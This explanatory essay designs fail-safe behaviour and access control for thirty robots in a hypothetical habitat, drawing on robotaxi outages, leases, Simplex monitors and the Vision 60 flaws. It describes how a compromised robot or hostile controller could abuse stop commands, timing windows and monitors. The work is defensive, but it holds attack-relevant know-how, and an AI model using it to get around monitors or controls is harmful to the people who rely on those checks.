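*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. A stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Firefighters had to move another at the burning substation to make room for more fire engines. A third held up a transit vehicle for 41 minutes. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a single call,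 mostly on hold. The city says its staff recorded only some of the incidents and that it can't fully separate the cars' effects from those of the power cut.

Most reports came in between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. The suspension stopped new trips but didn't clear the streets. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so somebody would have had to free them in the right order. That is hard for remote workers who handle each car as a separate case.

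### When every robot asks for help

Waymo blames the delays on a backlog of requests. (Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, which Waymo's answer to the commission doesn't mention.) The cars had their own sensors and computers, but they shared remote workers, and one event made many cars need those workers at once.

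The same thing could happen in the example base if one person answers questions from all thirty robots. Suppose each answer takes two minutes. On a normal day each robot asks a question every two hours, so the person is busy half the time. Then the lights fail, and each robot has a new question after ten minutes of work. The person still needs an hour to answer thirty questions, so each robot works for ten minutes in every hour and waits for fifty. On average, 25 of the thirty robots are standing still.

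Hiring a second person would only reduce the number to about twenty. Making the robots send fewer requests helps more, and Waymo took this approach. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, which reduces requests from cars there, and an internal alert warns staff when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that city supervisors at a March hearing doubted that the promised changes were enough.

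The state has since added its own rules. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says companies must answer emergency crews within 30 seconds and give them access to a manual override. Local officials can also close an area electronically, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave it. Some rules take effect in stages.

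### A hundred cars in Wuhan

On the evening of March 31, 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. A traffic officer put the number at 100 or more, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The doors still opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, and local media reported that some stayed inside for nearly two hours. One passenger said calls from the emergency button kept disconnecting and it took more than 20 calls to reach customer service, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

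Police blamed a system failure. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column on the same Chinese news site, 凤凰网, attributes the stoppage to a lost cloud link, after which each car carried out its "minimal risk" routine by stopping where it was. Several cars behind ran into them. The column's explanation fits what people saw, but Baidu had still not published a cause by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

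Apollo Go stayed off Wuhan's roads for about four months and then returned to outlying districts. China also stopped issuing new robotaxi permits in April, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). It has since resumed issuing them in some cities. The most useful change for a settlement is a draft national standard that requires a car to handle the situation with its own systems when communication is unreliable or remote help fails.

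### Stopping too often and too seldom

After this year's Fourth of July fireworks in San Francisco, several Waymo cars stood motionless in traffic for hours, and tow trucks had to remove some of them, NBC Palm Springs (2026) reported. Waymo said that the congestion had drained the cars' batteries. A robot that waits for help with its computers and sensors running can likewise use up the energy it needs to get out of the way.

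On November 18, several Waymo cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). This time Waymo had watched the storm approach and reduced its fleet beforehand, and it paused the service at around 11 a.m. (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). Taking machines out of service before a predictable emergency takes little effort, and a base could do the same when it expects a solar storm.

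A week earlier, California had banned Waymo's cars from freeways for the opposite fault. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three of them had driven into a closed construction zone, and that the state cited repeated incidents of this kind. Nobody was hurt, and nothing suggests that the changes made after the power cut were the cause. Still, making a machine less likely to stop will usually lead to fewer blocked roads but more machines where they shouldn't be.

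### Thirty robots and a hatch

In a habitat, the worst place for a robot to stop is a hatchway. Suppose a base has thirty robots, and each spends 2 percent of its time in hatchways. If one robot stops at a random moment, the chance that it blocks a hatch is 2 percent. If all thirty stop at once, the chance that at least one blocks a hatch is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 percent. A safety engineer who tested one robot at a time would find the stop acceptable and miss the much higher risk from stopping the whole fleet.

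Like a driver who stays out of a junction until there is room on the other side, a robot should enter a hatchway only when the floor beyond is clear. If it loses contact halfway, it should finish crossing before it stops. A probe in safe mode can drift, but a robot indoors always stops in somebody's way unless it has a place to go, so each zone also needs parking bays for its ten robots, with a few extra for visitors.

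The rule works for robots that still follow their software. A compromised robot may stop in the hatchway on purpose, so the base also needs to limit what such a robot can do.

### Refusing unless someone has granted access

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, sets out design principles that security engineers still use. One of them, "fail-safe defaults", is to base access on permission instead of exclusion. A breaker designed this way accepts orders only from robots on an approved list. The alternative is to accept orders from any sender that isn't on a list of banned robots.

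Mistakes in a list of permitted robots are easier to notice than mistakes in a list of banned ones. If a technician forgets to add a new robot to the permitted list, the breaker rejects its commands, and the crew soon finds out because the robot can't do its job. If the technician forgets to add a compromised robot to the banned list, the breaker accepts its commands, and nobody notices until the power goes out. Saltzer and Schroeder chose denying access by default because people quickly notice the errors it causes.

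They also called refusal a safe situation. That is mostly true for the files and programs they had in mind, since a file that nobody can open stays as it was. Refusing every command to an air valve also leaves the valve as it was, which may be wide open. In a settlement, refusal by default determines who can give orders, but the designer still has to decide what each machine does while it is refusing commands.

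### Permissions that run out

If a permission lasts until somebody cancels it, an intruder may be able to keep it in force by blocking the cancellation. *Leases* (1989), by Cary Gray and David Cheriton, describes a remedy, although it was meant to keep copies of files consistent, not to stop intruders. A *lease* is a permission that expires after a set time unless the issuer renews it. The issuer can take the permission away without sending a message, by not renewing it and waiting for it to expire.

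The example base could use leases of different lengths, depending on how much harm each permission allows:

| Permission | Duration | When it runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Move one breaker or valve | One command within 5 seconds | The equipment ignores the robot |
| Pass through a hatch | 2 minutes | The robot stays out, or finishes crossing |
| Work in its own zone | 10 minutes | The robot drives to a bay and parks |
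| Drive to the nearest bay | No time limit | The controllers can still cut its motor power |

If a robot's work permission lasts ten minutes and the robot renews it every two, it can miss four renewals in a row and keep working, so a radio failure of about eight minutes doesn't stop any robots. But a robot found to be compromised just after a renewal keeps its permission for another ten minutes, long enough to drive 600 meters at a walking speed of one meter per second. The crew can't wait that long for a dangerous robot and would have to cut its motors. Shorter permissions would reduce the risk from one robot but make it more likely that a brief radio failure sends the whole fleet to its bays.

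The last row of the table is there because of the Wuhan stoppage. If every permission expired when a server failed, all thirty robots would stop where they were. A sound robot therefore keeps permission to move out of the way, which requires an onboard map and enough battery. Each zone's controllers should also issue that zone's leases by vote, so that one failed or compromised server can't stop robots in other zones by not renewing their leases.

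Leases depend on clocks. If a breaker's clock is 30 seconds slow, an expired permission works there for an extra 30 seconds, and an intruder who can set the clock back can keep a permission valid indefinitely. The equipment should measure the time since it received the permission with its own timer, which no robot can reset.

### Withdrawing a robot's credentials

A robot whose permissions have expired still holds the secret key that proves its identity, and it can ask for new permissions. Once the crew distrusts a robot, they have to revoke that key, usually by adding the robot's certificate to a revocation list that every machine checks.

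When a web browser couldn't reach the server that lists revoked certificates, it typically accepted a site's certificate anyway, since otherwise a failed server would have made many websites unreachable. Adam Langley, a Google engineer, pointed out in 2012 that an attacker who controls the network can block the check, and compared it to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. Like the robotaxi companies, browser makers had to choose between a strict rule that lets one broken server cause a general stoppage and a lenient rule that fails during an attack.

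Short leases reduce the problem because only the controllers that issue them need an up-to-date list. A breaker that has not received notice of a withdrawal will accept the robot's last permission for a few seconds at most. Withdrawal should also end any open connections and replace every password the robot shared with other machines. Otherwise the intruder can return under another robot's name.

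### Limits in the equipment

Permissions restrict who can command a machine, but a built-in limit on what commands can do applies even to a robot with every permission.

Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993) gives the best-known evidence for such limits. The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. It relied more on software for safety than the older Therac-20, which had protective circuits and mechanical locks that worked independently of its computer. After the accidents, a Therac-20 user found that the older machine had one of the same software errors, but the error had only blown fuses.

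In the example base, the pipe from the oxygen reserve into each zone could have a restrictor, a narrow opening that lets through at most 0.5 kg an hour. That is up to 12 kg a day, enough for four people, who use about 3.4 kg. If a compromised robot opens the valve fully and breaks the handle off, a reserve of 100 kg still takes more than eight days to drain. The extra oxygen is also a fire risk, but in a zone of 300 cubic meters the level takes about a day and a half to rise from 21 percent to 23.5, a common limit for safe work. This gives the crew time to notice and close another valve upstream.

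Such a limit applies in an emergency as well as in an attack. After a serious leak the zone may need far more than 0.5 kg an hour, so it must also have a second, wider pipe with a valve that robots can't turn. An uncrewed base would have to do without the second pipe or rely on the controllers' vote to open its valve.

Breakers need a limit on how often they move. In a 2007 experiment, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a diesel generator of more than two megawatts by repeatedly opening and closing its breaker out of step with the grid. A timer in the breaker's own circuit could prevent it from closing again for a minute while still letting it open immediately in an overload.

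### A simple controller behind a complex one

Fixed limits suit valves and breakers, but a robot that moves among people needs limits that change with its speed and surroundings. Lui Sha described a way to provide them in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). The design is called Simplex, and it works as follows:

1. A complex controller, which may be an AI model that nobody fully understands, normally runs the machine.
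2. A simple controller waits in the background. It does the job less well, but it is small enough for engineers to check thoroughly or to prove correct.
3. At every step, a monitor works out whether the simple controller could still bring the machine to safety if it took over one step later. As long as the answer is yes, the complex controller stays in charge. Otherwise the simple one takes over.

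For a robot driving toward a wall, the simple controller only has to brake. If the robot moves at speed *v*, takes time *t* to react and can slow down at rate *a*, it needs a distance of

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

The monitor switches to braking before the gap to the wall shrinks to the robot's stopping distance. On a flat floor, the robot's deceleration is at most its tire grip multiplied by gravity, so its braking distance is about six times as long on the Moon as on Earth. With a grip of 0.5 and a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, a robot moving at one meter per second needs about 0.3 meters to stop on Earth and 0.8 on the Moon. At 10 km/h, it needs about 1.3 and 5.3 meters. A monitor set for Earth's gravity would therefore brake much too late on the Moon.

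Sha's group let people test the design over the web by sending in their own programs for balancing an upright pendulum, including programs with deliberate errors. When the pendulum wobbled too much, the system turned off the visitor's program and the simple controller restored the balance.

Ankush Desai, Shromona Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea for longer in *SOTER* (2019). A simulated drone flew between random points for 104 hours. The simple controllers took over from the complex ones 109 times to prevent a likely failure. The complex ones were in charge more than 96 percent of the time, so the protection reduced performance only slightly. The drone still crashed 34 times. Each time, the monitor had ordered the switch, but the computer was busy with other programs and didn't run the simple controller soon enough. A robot should therefore have a separate processor for braking.

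A separate processor also matters when the complex controller is hostile, because an intruder who can alter the monitor doesn't have to fool it. *S3A* (2013), by Sibin Mohan, Stanley Bak and colleagues, describes a version in which separate hardware timed each part of the control program. Added code changed the timing, and the hardware detected the change in under a microsecond. Even if an intruder kept the timing normal, the simple controller would still take over before the pendulum fell.

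Simplex protects only the condition someone has written down. If the rule is to avoid walls, a robot can still close an air valve without breaking it. The monitor also has to detect the wall, so it should get its signal directly from the bumper switch or a separate distance sensor.

### The stop command as a weapon

Every method so far ends with some machine stopping, which gives an intruder a reason to target the stop function. The Vision 60, the robot dog that lets an intruder lock out its operator, shows how easy that can be. According to *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), published in July by Spain's cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, the robot's control app did not check who was using it. Anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could watch its cameras, steer it and send commands including "stop" and "emergency stop".

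A second flaw let an intruder with a modified app join a session without the operator noticing. INCIBE rated the severity of the missing check and the lockout flaw at 8.7 out of 10 and recorded no known attacks. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) had already reported three other flaws in the same robot.

Together, these flaws let an intruder stop a robot that should be moving and keep one moving that its operator wants to stop. The usual defenses against these two attacks conflict. Demanding proof of identity for a stop command prevents false stops, but a person whose controller has lost its key then can't stop a robot that is about to crush somebody. Factories resolve this by putting a red button on the machine that anybody can press. This works well for one robot because a false stop wastes only a few minutes' work. But if thirty robots stop at once,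 the base could lose the use of its hatches and its repair crew.

The authority to stop robots should therefore depend on how many of them it affects. In the example base, it might work like this:

- Anybody can stop one robot with a button on its body. A compromised robot can press the button too, but it has to drive to each victim in turn, where people and cameras can see it.
- To stop all ten robots in a zone, three of that zone's four controllers have to agree.
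- No command stops the whole base. The crew has to stop each zone separately, so an intruder has no single message to forge.

Restarting a robot should require more authority than stopping it, and the stop command should only stop the robot. In the Vision 60, the same unprotected connection carried the emergency stop, the steering and the camera pictures.

Leases deal with blocked stop commands, because a robot that an intruder has cut off from its operator soon runs out of permissions. However, they also make jamming more effective. Someone who jams the radio in zone 2 for ten minutes sends all ten robots there to their bays, and signatures can't prevent that. The base can limit the damage by putting a wired data socket in every bay, so that parked robots can get new orders, and by making sure that the air keeps circulating for days without robots.

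### Four machines and their safe states

Before choosing a safe state, a designer has to know whether the orders or the machine can't be trusted. A sound machine may receive orders without a valid signature, or stop receiving orders at all. A machine that may be compromised can't be relied on to do anything sensible. In the following table, the first three machines are sound and have lost contact with the controllers. The robot appears twice because the two cases need different responses.

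| Machine | State to enter | Reason | Danger that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaker for the air circulation | Stay as it is, and open only if it measures an overload | Opening it would stop the air | If an intruder has already opened it, it stays open |
| Air supply valve | Let a mechanical regulator hold the pressure, through the restrictor | People need air even when nobody is in control | It can't keep up with a large leak, and the regulator may stick |
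| Airlock doors | Both shut, with hand-operated valves working | An open door could empty the zone | Someone outside has to get in by hand |
| Loaded robot that distrusts its orders | Clear the hatch, park, lower the load and brake | It can still move safely on its own | The load may arrive too late |
| Loaded robot that the base distrusts | Motor power off, brakes locked at once | Any further movement may be an attack | It may stop in a hatchway with its load in the air |

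The remaining danger from the breaker develops slowly enough to give the crew hours to act. Four people breathe out about 4 kg of carbon dioxide a day, which raises its concentration in a sealed 300-cubic-meter zone by about 0.7 percentage points a day. It can build up faster around someone sleeping in still air. The crew needs a hand lever on the breaker and an alarm that sounds when the fans stop, whatever the controllers report. The breaker also needs a place for a padlock, so that nobody can switch it back on while someone is repairing the cable.

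Breakers for robot chargers should open when they lose contact. A robot that can't recharge will eventually run down, which limits how long an intruder can use it. The uncompromised robots will run down too, so the crew needs a way to close one charger's breaker by hand.

Air pressure can hold the airlock doors shut if both open toward the habitat's interior. On a door of two square meters, normal air pressure exerts 200,000 newtons, about the weight of 20 tonnes on Earth, and no robot at the base could pull against that. An intruder would first have to let the air out of the space behind the door. The airlock's valves should be narrow, and a mechanical link should prevent the valve to the outside and the valve to the cabin from being open at the same time.

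A person returning from outside can then open the outer door once the airlock is empty of air, close it by hand and let air in from the cabin. This fails if a robot has stopped in the outer doorway, since the airlock can't fill with that door open. A base with people outside therefore needs a second airlock, far enough away that one robot can't block both.

The loaded robot is the hardest case because it may be unclear which row of the table applies. Suppose a robot carrying an oxygen tank stops answering in the hatchway between zones 2 and 3. If its radio has failed, it will clear the hatch within seconds, and cutting its power would leave it blocking the way. If an intruder controls it, those seconds may be enough to ram the door frame with the tank. The controllers could wait five seconds while sensors in the hatch frame check that the robot is moving steadily through, and cut its power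 if it speeds up, turns or stops. An intruder who knows the rule can still use the five seconds, so the hatch frame has to survive one collision with a loaded robot at the highest speed the motors allow there.
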